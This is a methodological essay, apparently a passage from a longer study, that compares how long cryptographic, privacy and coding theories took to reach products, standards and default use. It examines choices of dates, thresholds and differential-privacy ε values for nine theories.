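Diffie and Hellman announced the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman followed with a practical scheme in 1977. But James Ellis, at the British signals agency GCHQ, had already argued in a secret 1970 report that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a scheme essentially the same as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found one like Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. GCHQ did not disclose the work until 1997.

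HTTPS arrived in 1994, 24 years after Ellis's report and 18 years after the 1976 paper. Anyone who calculated the lag before 1997 would have got 18 years, because Ellis's report was still secret. Ellis credited a wartime Bell Laboratories report on scrambling telephone calls, so the first idea could be dated even earlier.

The public date is the better default for measuring how long a theory takes to spread, because companies and standards bodies could not use a result they had never heard of. The secret date is the right one for measuring how long a capable organisation can hold an idea without using it. A well-made data set would record both dates and use the same one throughout.

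Sometimes practice comes before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the theory of how efficient such engines can be in 1824, which gives a lag of −112 years. Differential privacy is a milder case, because any survey that used Warner's spinner before 2006 gave its respondents a differentially private guarantee before the concept had been defined.

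Negative lags distort averages. Three theories with lags of 15, 20 and −112 years have a mean lag of about −26 years, which describes none of them. It is better to report the share of cases in which practice came first, and then average the remaining lags. A field where that share is high can evidently make progress without waiting for theory. The share is less informative about guarantees, such as knowing how good a design can get. Engineers built engines for a century without Carnot's theory, but they could not have known how close their designs were to the best possible.

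### Three tests for a start date

A start date that is going to support a forecast should pass three tests.

- Somebody can document it, with a dated paper, report or program that others can check.
- An observer could have identified it at the time, without knowing which theories would succeed.
- An observer can identify it in the same way in the field being forecast.

The documentation test is the easiest of the three tests to pass. All four start dates for differential privacy pass it, though GCHQ's work would have failed it until 1997.

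| Start | Could an observer have identified it at the time? | Can an observer identify the equivalent in alignment theory? |
|---|---|---|
| 1965, Warner | No, because it was a paper about surveys | No, the equivalent may be in an unrelated field |
| 1977, Dalenius | Yes, as a proposed definition | Yes, as any proposed definition |
| 2003, Dinur and Nissim | Yes, as a proved limit | Only where researchers agree on a model to prove things about |
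| 2006, Dwork and colleagues | As a definition with a working method, yes; as the correct definition, no | Yes, if the rule doesn't require the definition to be correct |

The 2006 start can pass all three tests if the lag is measured from any formal definition published together with a proved, efficient method of meeting it, rather than from the correct definition. An observer can apply that rule on the day a paper appears. The rule also covers definitions that later lost out to others, including k-anonymity if its methods count as efficient, and a forecaster has to track what happened to each one.

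## Choosing the end: first product, standard or default use

Differential privacy's lag ranged from 15 to 56 years depending on the start date, with the end fixed at August 2021. For public-key cryptography, the start can be fixed at Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper, and the lag is then 15 to 50 years, depending on which later event counts as deployment.

A first product is evidence that the theory can work outside research, and a standard is evidence that competing firms have agreed on how to implement it. Only default use is evidence that the theory protects people who have never heard of it.

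### One start and six ends

Most people now use public-key cryptography through HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic using a second protocol, originally SSL and later its successor, TLS.

| End event | Date | What dates it | Lag from 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, a program for encrypting email | 1991 | Release of the program | 15 years |
| SSL in web browsers | 1995 | Release of the protocol | 19 years |
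| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | Publication of the specification | 23 years |
| HTTPS for half of web page loads | 2016 or 2017 | Usage data from browsers | 40 or 41 years |
| Chrome tries HTTPS first for all users | 2023 | Google's rollout | 47 years |
| Chrome asks all users before connecting without HTTPS | 2026 | Google's rollout | 50 years |

The release date of a program is usually easy to find, but calling it the first means ruling out every earlier program. PGP, which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away in 1991, is often chosen as the first program to use public-key cryptography. But the office software Lotus Notes had used the technology since 1989, which would cut the lag to 13 years. The date for browsers is also uncertain by a year. Garfinkel dates HTTPS to 1994, when the browser company Netscape created it, but the first public version of SSL came out in 1995.

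A standard has a clear publication date, but an analyst must still decide which standard counts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, published TLS 1.0 in January 1999 as a modest revision of the SSL version that browsers already used. TLS relies on X.509, a digital certificate format that dates from 1988. An analyst who accepted any standard built on public keys would therefore get a lag of 12 years, shorter than the lag to either PGP or Lotus Notes.

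A standard is also poor evidence of use. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, used data from Firefox, which their employer, Mozilla, makes. In 2014, 15 years after the TLS 1.0 standard, Firefox loaded under 30% of web pages over HTTPS. The share roughly doubled between 2016 and 2019. They suggest several possible causes, including Let's Encrypt, a service that gives websites free certificates, and search engines that ranked encrypted sites higher.

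### Dating the halfway point

Default use is the hardest end date to determine because it requires both a measure and a threshold. Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (November 2016) that desktop Chrome users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS. They spent two-thirds of their browsing time on such pages, so a measure based on time would have passed 50% earlier.

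Firefox data give a slightly later date. According to Threatpost, a security news site, HTTPS passed 50% of Firefox page loads on a single day in October, and the two-week average passed 50% about three months later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, put the halfway point for internet traffic in February 2017 (EFF, 2017).

These sources agree to within a few months, but they all depend on what a browser counts as a page load. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues describe two people who search Google and visit the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so she loads Google once and her HTTPS share is 10%. Bob uses the back button and reloads Google before each result, so his share is 50%. Sites such as Facebook cause a similar problem because they change what is on the screen without loading a new page,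 so an hour on Facebook may count as one page load or a great many.

Felt and colleagues compared several measures as of February 2017. HTTPS had a majority on desktop computers by every measure. In Chrome on Android phones, it had less than half of page loads by the strict count, and less than half of browsing time. They suspected that phone users did their searching and social networking in apps, which left the browser with more of the small, unencrypted sites. Half of the top websites still didn't use HTTPS by default, and most smaller ones didn't support it at all. Counting websites instead of page loads would have put the halfway point later.

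Worldwide averages also hide large differences between countries. In early 2025, Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that HTTPS carried 98.0% of Firefox page loads in Denmark but 51.2% in Sudan. With the same 50% threshold, the lag could be several years longer for Sudan than for Denmark.

The exact threshold affects the lag for HTTPS much less than choosing a different event, such as PGP or TLS 1.0, because HTTPS use rose quickly once it started to rise. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS carried 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95% to 99% by about 2020. A threshold of 20% would give a lag of at most 39 years, and a threshold of 95% would give about 44.

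### What Chrome changed in 2023 and 2026

By 2020 nearly all page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, but Google kept changing the browser's settings, which gives two more possible end dates. In 2022 Chrome added an option, "Always Use Secure Connections", that warns users before opening an unencrypted site. Few people seek out such options. About two million Firefox users have ever switched on Mozilla's equivalent, and about a third switched it off again.

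In October 2023 Google began automatically upgrading connections to HTTPS for all Chrome users, according to Vumetric's *Google Chrome now auto-upgrades to secure connections for all users* (2023). When a user follows an old link to an unencrypted address, Chrome tries HTTPS first and falls back to the unencrypted version if that fails.

Thompson and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, announced in October 2025 that the warning would become the default a year later. Google kept to the plan, and Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) confirms that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection. The warning does not appear for addresses on private networks, such as a home router's settings page, because their owners can't get publicly trusted certificates for them. In early data, nearly 95% of desktop users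 saw no warning in a given week.

The warning may be a reasonable end point for a 50-year lag, even though very few people see it. Thompson and colleagues argue that a high share of HTTPS does not make users safe, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted connection to send somebody to a malicious page. Users don't notice many of these connections, because an old address may instantly redirect to the encrypted site. Chrome's older "Not Secure" label appeared only after the connection had been made, when the harm might already have been done.

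Their argument is a good reason to use the 2026 date when the question is protection from an opponent who can choose where to strike, because a share of page loads measures only average exposure. But 2026 is the date for one browser, and Google describes Chrome as the first to make the warning a default. Most desktop users were getting encryption without asking for it by 2017. The 41-year lag to that date is better for comparing public-key cryptography with theories in other fields, where usage figures are likely to be the best data available.

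### How much use counts as widespread

Energy researchers also have difficulty deciding when a technology has arrived. In their 2018 study, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues found no agreed definition in the earlier literature. The thresholds they collected differ in both the percentage and the quantity it is measured against.

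| Name of the measure | Threshold | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Market potential | 1–50% | The most adoption the technology could reach |
| Pervasive diffusion | 5–50% | Commercial market |
| End of the formative phase | 10% | Eventual peak in units or capacity |
| Early majority | 15–50% | Potential adopters |
| Means to market | 20% | Target users whom distributors can reach |
| New fuel or prime mover | 25% | Global energy supply |

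The last column matters as much as the percentages. A type of power station could pass 20% of its own eventual peak without ever supplying 25% of the world's energy. The "means to market" measure is about whether people could buy the product, so a technology could meet it with very few users.

Gross and colleagues set the end date at the point when a technology reached 20% of its peak number in use, or of peak installed capacity for power stations. They accepted that 15% or 50% might have been just as reasonable. They dated invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype. For solar power that was 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell, although the underlying effect had been known since the late 1870s. They applied both dates to 13 technologies, all of which had succeeded in at least some markets.

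The median lag was 32 years. The shortest was 20, for the flat-screen LCD television, and the longest was 69, for the car in the United States. Four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and household products. Products that replaced something similar, such as mobile phones and energy-saving bulbs, tended to have shorter lags than those that needed a new market. The groups are small, and Gross and colleagues caution against firm conclusions.

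#### When the peak is still to come

A threshold of 20% of the peak can't be calculated while use is still growing, because nobody knows the peak yet. Gross and colleagues used the latest figure instead. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest number on record at the time, and had passed 20% of that in 1954. If the number peaks at 350 million, the threshold will be 70 million and the lag for the car will be longer than 69 years.

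The error is largest for technologies that are growing fast. If use of a product doubles every five years, it was at one-fifth of its present level about 11.6 years ago. A study done 30 years after the start date will therefore find a lag of about 18 years, and a study done five years later will find a lag of about 23 years. The measured lag grows by one year for every year the researchers wait, until growth slows.

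The more recent products in Gross and colleagues' sample seemed to have spread faster, but they warned that their definition tends to make recent products look faster. Cathode-ray television, whose numbers peaked in the mid-1990s, has a final lag of 44 years, while the lags for wind and solar power may still grow. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the method.

LED lights are a more extreme case. They made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, and Gross and colleagues state that LEDs had not yet reached the threshold. They still recorded a lag of 24 years for LEDs, counting from invention in 1992 to the latest data, so the true lag must be longer. The median for the 13 technologies stays at 32 years if LEDs crossed the threshold by 2024, but it could rise as far as 39 if they took longer.

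Any date for when differential privacy reached "20% of peak use" would be a guess about the future, because nobody knows how many organisations will eventually use it. A share of page loads does not have this problem, because it can't go above 100%.

#### Two medians of 18 and a median of 32

Gross and colleagues also split each history at the point when the technology entered the market. The median was 18 years before market entry and 18 years after, but the median for the whole history was 32 years, not 36. The three medians come from different technologies, and none of the 13 took 18 years for both stages. The compact fluorescent bulb has the median total, with 5 years to reach the market and 27 more to reach 20% of its peak. Nuclear power in France has the median first stage but took 39 years overall.

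The two stages average 17.2 and 19.3 years, a total of 36.5, when calculated from the dates that Gross and colleagues give. The car and solar power, which took 69 and 55 years, raise the mean total above the median.

The boundary between stages can also depend on judgement. European rules restricted the use of gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Efficient gas turbines then entered the British market and reached the threshold in 5 years. Gross and colleagues counted the restricted years as part of the second stage, making it 20 years long. Counting only the 5 years after 1990 lowers the median length of the second stage from 18 years to 16, but the total for gas turbines stays at 46 years.

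### The technique without the guarantee

Usage shares measure how many people have a technique, but a theorem applies only to systems that meet its conditions. Its guarantee is deployed when a system in use meets those conditions, which may happen later than the first product or never. Chrome's change in 2023, for example, spread the technique, but the browser could still fall back to an unencrypted connection without asking the user.

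The gap is easy to see in differential privacy because the strength of the protection is measured by a number, the privacy loss ε. One person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Any finite ε satisfies the definition, so an organisation can truthfully call a release differentially private even when ε is too large to protect anyone in the worst case.

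The 2020 census is the best-known example. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on Desfontaines's blog, gives the privacy loss of the redistricting file as ρ = 2.63. The Census Bureau adopted the later variant of the definition, which measures privacy loss with ρ (rho). A standard formula converts it to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), where δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. With δ at 1 in 100,000, ε is about 13.6, and e^13.6 is about 800,000. The Bureau gave ε as 19.61 because it used a much smaller δ and added separate figures for people and housing.

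Many people who rely on census data thought the Bureau's settings added too much noise. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method, arguing that it would distort the figures for drawing electoral districts, and a federal court rejected the state's request that June. The Bureau had meanwhile responded to complaints about accuracy by raising ε from 12.2 in its April test data to 19.61 in the final settings. To a privacy researcher, though, a limit that lets one person's record make a result hundreds of thousands of times more likely gives almost no protection.

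The main defence of a large ε is that it describes the worst case. The Bureau divided the total among many tables and several sizes of area, so any one figure uses only a small part, and an attacker would have to combine them all to do the damage that the total allows. Desfontaines adds that the Bureau's ε values look larger than some others because the Bureau compares data sets by replacing a record, not by adding or removing one. These are fair points, but relying on them replaces a proved limit with a judgement about what attackers are likely to do, and much of the theory's appeal was that it avoided such judgements.

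Harvard SEAS reports Dwork's view that the choice to use differential privacy is always a policy decision, not a technical one. A researcher who wants to date the deployed guarantee should therefore set a maximum ε before looking at the cases. The census lag is 15 years from the 2006 definition if any finite value is accepted, but if the maximum is 1, the census has not yet reached its end date.

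The guarantee has also weakened since August 2021, because privacy losses add up when several releases use the same people's data. Desfontaines lists five more releases from the 2020 census, the largest with a ρ of 19.776. Together with the redistricting file, they have a total ρ of about 55.4, which the same formula converts to an ε of about 106. That is an upper limit on the total loss, but a much weaker guarantee than the one that came with the redistricting file.

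Comparing ε between organisations is difficult because they don't all protect the same thing.

| Deployment | ε | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's map of US broadband coverage | 0.2 | A user |
| Google's reports on movement during the pandemic | 2.64 | One user's data for a day |
| Apple's emoji suggestions | 4 | One user's data for a day |
| Census Bureau's OnTheMap, on where people live and work | 8.6 | A person |
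| LinkedIn's audience statistics | 34.9 | One user's data for a month, for each analyst |

Apple's privacy-loss limit of 4 covers a single day, so it isn't necessarily stricter than the Census Bureau's 8.6. Over 30 days the losses could add up to 120, although Apple also removes identifying details and shuffles the data, which probably makes the actual guarantee stronger.

Sometimes the theorem's conditions fail altogether. One of LinkedIn's reports on the job market includes a preparatory step that isn't differentially private, so Desfontaines concludes that nobody can state an exact guarantee for it. A project that shared data from smart electricity meters used random sampling to reduce its privacy loss. Its paper multiplied an ε of 6.8 by the fraction sampled, 0.124, and reported 0.843. The correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)), gives 4.72, which means one person's record could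 change the odds of a result by a factor of about 112, not 2.3. Anyone who relied on the published figure would have wrongly counted the project as a deployment with a strong guarantee and used its date.

Guarantees can also lapse. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Google says it intends Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common type of public key, from 15 March 2027, partly because of the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Websites that depend on those authorities will have to get new certificates, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. A record of deployed guarantees should therefore have a column for the date each one ended.

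### Lists and registries

A press release that mentions differential privacy is not enough to date a deployed guarantee, because it may leave out ε or what ε covers. Desfontaines started his list of projects in 2021 and restricts the main part to those that publish both. He puts projects that only mention the technique in a separate section at the end, so researchers can easily distinguish documented guarantees from claims to use the method.

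The list is less useful for dates. It describes OnTheMap as the first real-world deployment and gives its settings but not its year. Researchers published its method in 2008, which would make the lag from definition to first product about 2 years, compared with 15 years for the redistricting file. The list also relies on one person to keep it up to date.

In 2018, Dwork and two colleagues proposed a public registry of deployments. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, built a prototype and filled it with 21 deployments. They sort entries into three levels of detail. The first covers basic facts, including the year of publication. For products released repeatedly, they suggest using the year of the first release. The second level adds ε and what it covers. The third is a full account of the method, including any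 steps or figures that the guarantee leaves out.

A researcher could use these fields to date two possible ends. The first product would be the earliest entry of any kind, and the first deployed guarantee would be the earliest entry with enough detail and an ε below a chosen maximum. Researchers who chose the same maximum would get the same years.

The registry would still have gaps. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey that found at least 42 deployments, twice as many as they entered. The 16 practitioners they interviewed liked the idea but worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public, so organisations with weak settings may be the least likely to take part. The earliest entry therefore shows only that the first product appeared no later than that year.

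A version of the registry is now online. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed hosting it, but Harvard SEAS reported that a final decision was still pending. Even a complete registry could not show when differential privacy became the default, because it would include only the releases that used it. To calculate their share, someone would also have to count the releases that could have used it but did not.

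## Nine theories dated under every start and end

Garfinkel's timeline of public-key cryptography and differential privacy lists more than one event in year 0 for each field. He counts from 1978 and 2006, but the other events could also serve as start dates. For cryptography, the events are Diffie and Hellman's paper (1976), the RSA scheme of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977) and a proposal for digital certificates (1978). For differential privacy, they are the papers of 2003 and 2006. The table below gives all six combinations of start dates, with web encryption (1994) and the census release (2021) as the end dates.

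| Cryptography counted from | Lag to web encryption | Differential privacy counted from 2003 (18 years) | Differential privacy counted from 2006 (15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 18 years | Level | 3 years faster |
| 1977 | 17 years | 1 year slower | 2 years faster |
| 1978 | 16 years | 2 years slower | 1 year faster |

Differential privacy is faster in three comparisons, slower in two and level in one. If the end dates are instead those of PGP (1991) and the Census Bureau's commuting map, OnTheMap (2009), differential privacy is faster from every start, with a lag of at most 6 years against at least 13 for cryptography. If the end is default use, cryptography reached it in 2017 and differential privacy has not.

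Garfinkel's date for OnTheMap is probably a year late. Andersson, in *Formal Privacy Guarantees and Analytical Validity of OnTheMap Public-use Data*, dates the release of Version 3, whose privacy guarantees rest on differential privacy, to September 2008. Abowd (2021), one of the method's designers, also gives 2008 in *Declaration of John M. Abowd*, a statement to a federal court, and calls the map the first production use of differential privacy anywhere. The map itself was first released in 2006, according to *OnTheMap Version 3.1* (Holly, 2008), a Census Bureau notice.

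Counting from the 2006 definition, the lag is 2 years with the corrected date and 3 years, or 50% longer, with Garfinkel's.

The map also may not have met the definition. Its designers, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues (2008), explain in *Privacy* that some existing definitions did not fit the map and others made the data useless by guarding against very unlikely breaches, so they used a looser guarantee. Someone who insisted on the exact 2006 definition might choose RAPPOR, the tool Google introduced in 2014 to collect statistics from browsers, as the end point and get a lag of 8 years.

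### Rules for dating

The same problems arise for other theories, so comparing nine of them requires rules that apply to every row.

- Only public dates count. GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography does not start the clock.
- A first idea has to be particular to the theory. Shannon's 1948 theorem set a goal that several families of codes share, so it does not date any one of them. If it did, the lag from first idea to first product for polar codes would be 70 years, not 12.
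- Some theories introduced a new property, and their definition dates from its first formal statement. Others found a new way to achieve an old property. Their definition dates from the first formal statement of the mathematical problem or family of codes they rely on.
- Each row follows one version of a theory from start to end.
- A standard can come from a formal standards body or an open consortium.
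- Default use means more than half of a named market.

"Not yet" means no documented event had met the rule by October 2026. Each lag is the difference between two calendar years, so it can be wrong by up to a year.

### What fixes each date

Diffie and Hellman published the first idea for public-key encryption in 1976, and the RSA scheme provided an efficient construction in 1977. In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali defined security by requiring that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper with realistic computing power no useful information about its contents, and cryptographers still build on that property. The end dates come from the X.509 certificate format (1988), Lotus Notes (1989) and HTTPS passing half of web page loads (2017).

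Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same job using points on a curve, which allows much shorter keys. Miller and Koblitz proposed it independently in 1985, and Miller already estimated that his key exchange would run about 20% faster than Diffie and Hellman's. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted an elliptic-curve signature scheme in 1998, and Microsoft used elliptic curves to protect Windows Media files from 2000. The evidence for default use comes from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic. Its *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that one elliptic-curve method secured almost all traffic in 2024.

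A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced and defined the concept in 1985. In 2013 a system called Pinocchio could prove that a computer had run a program correctly, using a 288-byte proof no matter how long the program ran. Zcash, a digital currency that can hide who paid whom and how much, launched in 2016.

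Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos raised the possibility in 1978, and Gentry gave the first construction in 2009. Fan and Vercauteren published a more efficient scheme in 2012, which Apple later used in its iPhone software. An open consortium, HomomorphicEncryption.org, issued a specification in 2018. Microsoft's Edge browser began using homomorphic encryption in 2021 to check whether users' passwords had leaked, without learning the passwords.

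Lattice-based key exchange relies on problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Cloudflare dates the first proposals to 1996. In 2005, Regev stated learning with errors, the problem behind today's schemes. In 2015, researchers published New Hope, a scheme fast enough for Google to test in Chrome the next year. Cloudflare switched on a lattice-based method for nearly all its customers' websites in October 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard in August 2024, and by late October 2025 most of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used lattice-based key exchange.

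For differential privacy, the first idea is Dalenius's 1977 account of disclosure, and the definition and efficient construction both date from 2006.

Reed–Solomon codes treat a block of data as a polynomial and send more values of it than the receiver needs to recover the data. Reed and Solomon published them in 1960, and Berlekamp found a fast way to decode them in 1968. The compact disc, which uses the codes, arrived in 1982, and the space agencies' joint standards committee published a specification for them in 1984. By 1992, CDs made up more than half of the albums sold in the United States.

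Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes use many checks, each covering only a few bits. Gallager described them in his 1960 thesis, and in 1996 MacKay and Neal showed that ordinary computers could decode them at rates close to Shannon's limit. In 2005, the European standards body ETSI published a satellite television standard that uses them, and broadcasters began using it the same year.

Polar codes turn many copies of a noisy channel into some that are nearly perfect and others that are nearly useless, and send data only over the good ones. Arıkan published the underlying idea in 2006. In 2008 he defined the codes and proved that they reach Shannon's capacity. Tal and Vardy's 2011 decoder made them competitive at practical lengths. In its first 5G specification, released in December 2017, the standards group for mobile networks chose polar codes for control signals and LDPC codes for data.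 The first 5G networks opened in 2018. Counterpoint Research found that 5G phones passed half of global smartphone sales in January 2022, which is the default-use date for both codes.

| Theory | First idea | Correct definition | Efficient construction | First product | Standard | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 1976 | 1982 | 1977 | 1989 | 1988 | 2017 |
| Elliptic-curve cryptography | 1985 | 1985 | 1985 | 2000 | 1998 | 2024 |
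| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 1985 | 2013 | 2016 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 1978 | 2009 | 2012 | 2021 | 2018 | Not yet |
| Lattice-based key exchange | 1996 | 2005 | 2015 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Differential privacy | 1977 | 2006 | 2006 | 2008 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Reed–Solomon codes | 1960 | 1960 | 1968 | 1982 | 1984 | 1992 |
| LDPC codes | 1960 | 1960 | 1996 | 2005 | 2005 | 2022 |
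| Polar codes | 2006 | 2008 | 2011 | 2018 | 2017 | 2022 |

In four of the seven rows that have a standard, the standard came before the first product. The gaps are three years or less, and an overlooked earlier product could reverse the order in any of these rows. The first-product column is the weakest in the table because firms often don't announce what mathematics their products use.

A "not yet" entry also depends on the dating rules. NIST's 2025 guidelines on differential privacy explain how to evaluate a claim, not how to build a system. *A bottom-up approach to making differential privacy ubiquitous*, a talk on Desfontaines's blog, describes differential privacy as the default tool in academia for weighing privacy against accuracy, and contrasts this with the number of real-world deployments. Default use has to be measured among the people who publish data rather than those who study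 how to protect it.

### The most disputable date in each row

| Theory | Event | Date used | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Correct definition | 1982 | 1976, if Diffie and Hellman's looser description of a public-key system is enough |
| Elliptic-curve cryptography | Default use | 2024 | As early as 2017, when HTTPS passed half of page loads |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Efficient construction | 2013 | 1986, when Fiat and Shamir found a cheap way to prove identity |
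| Fully homomorphic encryption | Standard | 2018 | Later or not yet, if only formal bodies such as ISO count |
| Lattice-based key exchange | Efficient construction | 2015 | 1996, if the early lattice scheme NTRU counts |
| Differential privacy | First idea | 1977 | 1965, if Warner's randomised response counts |
| Reed–Solomon codes | First product | 1982 | 1977, when the Voyager space probes launched with an encoder on board |
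| LDPC codes | Efficient construction | 1996 | 1960, since Gallager's thesis included a decoder, though it was too slow for the computers of the time |
| Polar codes | Default use | 2022 | Not yet, if the measure is mobile subscriptions, about a third of which were 5G at the end of 2025 |

Changing one date can mean changing the rest of the row. If the efficient construction for zero-knowledge proofs is a 1986 proof of identity that needs little computation, the first product should be a smart card or something similar, and the standard could be the identity-proof standard that ISO published in 1999. Measuring from the 1986 construction to the 2016 product would give a 30-year lag between two different versions of the theory.

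### The lattice date, which is still moving

Lattice-based key exchange passed half of traffic so recently that the date depends on whose traffic is counted. On Cloudflare's network, its share of human web traffic rose from 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) to 52% in Cloudflare's review of that year, and had passed 65% by April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). A later Tom's Hardware article, *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, gives 73%.

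The share passed half later if bots are counted. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a commercial site's compilation of Cloudflare data, puts the share of all requests at 32.04% in the third quarter of 2025 and 57.30% a year later. If the share rose evenly, it passed half in spring 2026, and counting bots adds a year to each lag that ends at default use.

Cloudflare's share is probably higher than that of the web as a whole. A connection uses the new method only if the browser and the server both support it, and according to Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, the company has enabled it on every domain it serves. A scan in September 2025 found support on 39% of the top 100,000 domains, up from 28% six months earlier. An analyst who counted websites would therefore have recorded the method as not yet deployed in 2025.

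The new key exchange stops a future quantum computer from decrypting traffic recorded now, but it does not stop an attacker who already has such a computer from impersonating a website. Websites prove their identity with digital signatures, and in October 2025 no public website certificate used a quantum-resistant one. Browsers combine the lattice method with an elliptic-curve one in case either fails, so a single connection can count towards default use in both rows.

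### Shortest and longest lags

Each theory has three possible start dates and three possible end dates, which gives nine lags. The table shows the three lags that end at the first product, each with the theory's rank in brackets (1 is the fastest), and then the shortest and longest of all nine. "At least" marks a lag that was still growing in 2026.

| Theory | First idea to first product | Definition to first product | Construction to first product | Shortest of nine | Longest of nine |
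|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 13 (2) | 7 (2) | 12 (7) | 6 | 41 |
| Elliptic-curve cryptography | 15 (3) | 15 (5) | 15 (9) | 13 | 39 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 31 (6=) | 31 (8) | 3 (2) | 3 | At least 41 |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 43 (8) | 12 (4) | 9 (5=) | 6 | At least 48 |
| Lattice-based key exchange | 26 (5) | 17 (6) | 7 (3=) | 7 | 29 |
| Differential privacy | 31 (6=) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) | 2 | At least 49 |
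| Reed–Solomon codes | 22 (4) | 22 (7) | 14 (8) | 14 | 32 |
| LDPC codes | 45 (9) | 45 (9) | 9 (5=) | 9 | 62 |
| Polar codes | 12 (1) | 10 (3) | 7 (3=) | 6 | 16 |

Polar codes have the narrowest range of lags, 10 years, partly because they are the youngest theory in the table and their dates fall close together. Among theories that have reached every end date, LDPC codes have the widest range, from 9 to 62 years.

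### Medians for each pair of events

The fourth column covers every theory that has reached the end event. The fifth covers only the six that have reached all three ends.

| Start | End | Theories that reached it | Median lag | Median for the same six theories | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | First product | 9 | 26 | 18.5 | 12–45 |
| First idea | Standard | 7 | 24 | 18.5 | 11–45 |
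| First idea | Default use | 6 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 16–62 |
| Correct definition | First product | 9 | 15 | 16 | 2–45 |
| Correct definition | Standard | 7 | 13 | 16 | 6–45 |
| Correct definition | Default use | 6 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 14–62 |
| Efficient construction | First product | 9 | 9 | 10.5 | 2–15 |
| Efficient construction | Standard | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6–16 |
| Efficient construction | Default use | 6 | 25 | 25 | 10–40 |

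The medians run from 9 years to 35.5, so the choice of events can change a typical lag about fourfold.

Comparing rows with different numbers of theories can mislead. The median from first idea to standard (24 years) is shorter than the median from first idea to first product (26) because it leaves out zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, which have no standard and each took 31 years to reach a product. For the seven theories that do have standards, the median to first product is 22 years. Dropping unfinished cases makes a field look faster than it is, and the effect is largest for the last end event, which has the most of them.

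Whether the start or the end matters more also depends on which theories are included. With all nine theories, and first product as the end, moving the start from first idea to efficient construction shortens the median lag by 17 years. With only the six that have reached every end, the same move shortens it by 8 years, while moving the end from first product to default use lengthens it by 17. The other three all took decades to get from first idea to efficient construction, so leaving them out makes the start seem less important.

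### How the ranking changes

Elliptic-curve cryptography is the third fastest theory to reach a first product when measured from the first idea, and the slowest when measured from an efficient construction. Zero-knowledge proofs move from joint sixth to second. The two rankings have a rank correlation of about −0.3, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. With nine theories, that is weak evidence of any relationship, and it gives no support for using one ranking in place of the other.

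Changing the end date also changes the order. Among the six theories in default use, public-key encryption is second fastest from first idea to first product but fifth fastest from first idea to default use. Lattice-based key exchange moves from fifth to second. In 11 of the 15 pairs of these theories, each theory is faster than the other under at least one of the nine intervals.

The choice of start date also changes which field looks faster. The median lag from first idea to first product is 22 years for the three coding theories and 26 for the five cryptographic ones. From definition to first product, it is 22 years for coding and 15 for cryptography. From efficient construction to first product, it is 9 years for both. With so few theories, each median is the lag of a single theory.

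### Which findings hold

Under every alternative date in the table of disputes, none of the nine theories reached default use in less than 10 years from its efficient construction or 14 years from its definition. The three that have not reached default use had all passed both ages by 2026. These minimum lags depend on the 50% threshold for default use. Lattice-based key exchange was already used for 29% of Cloudflare's human traffic at the start of 2025, so with a 25% threshold its lag from an efficient construction would be 9 years or less.

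Polar codes had shorter lags than elliptic-curve cryptography, Reed–Solomon codes and LDPC codes under all nine intervals. But this ranking depends on which event is dated as the first idea. If that were Shannon's 1948 theorem for all three codes, polar codes would have the longest lag to a first product of any theory in the table.

With the construction dates in the table, every theory also reached a product within 15 years of an efficient construction. This is partly circular, because those dates favour methods that led to products. The maximum rises from 15 to 45 years if Gallager's original decoder counts as the efficient construction for LDPC codes. The 9-year median is less sensitive to the choice of dates. Replacing only one of the three disputed construction dates leaves it at 9, and replacing all three raises it to 14.

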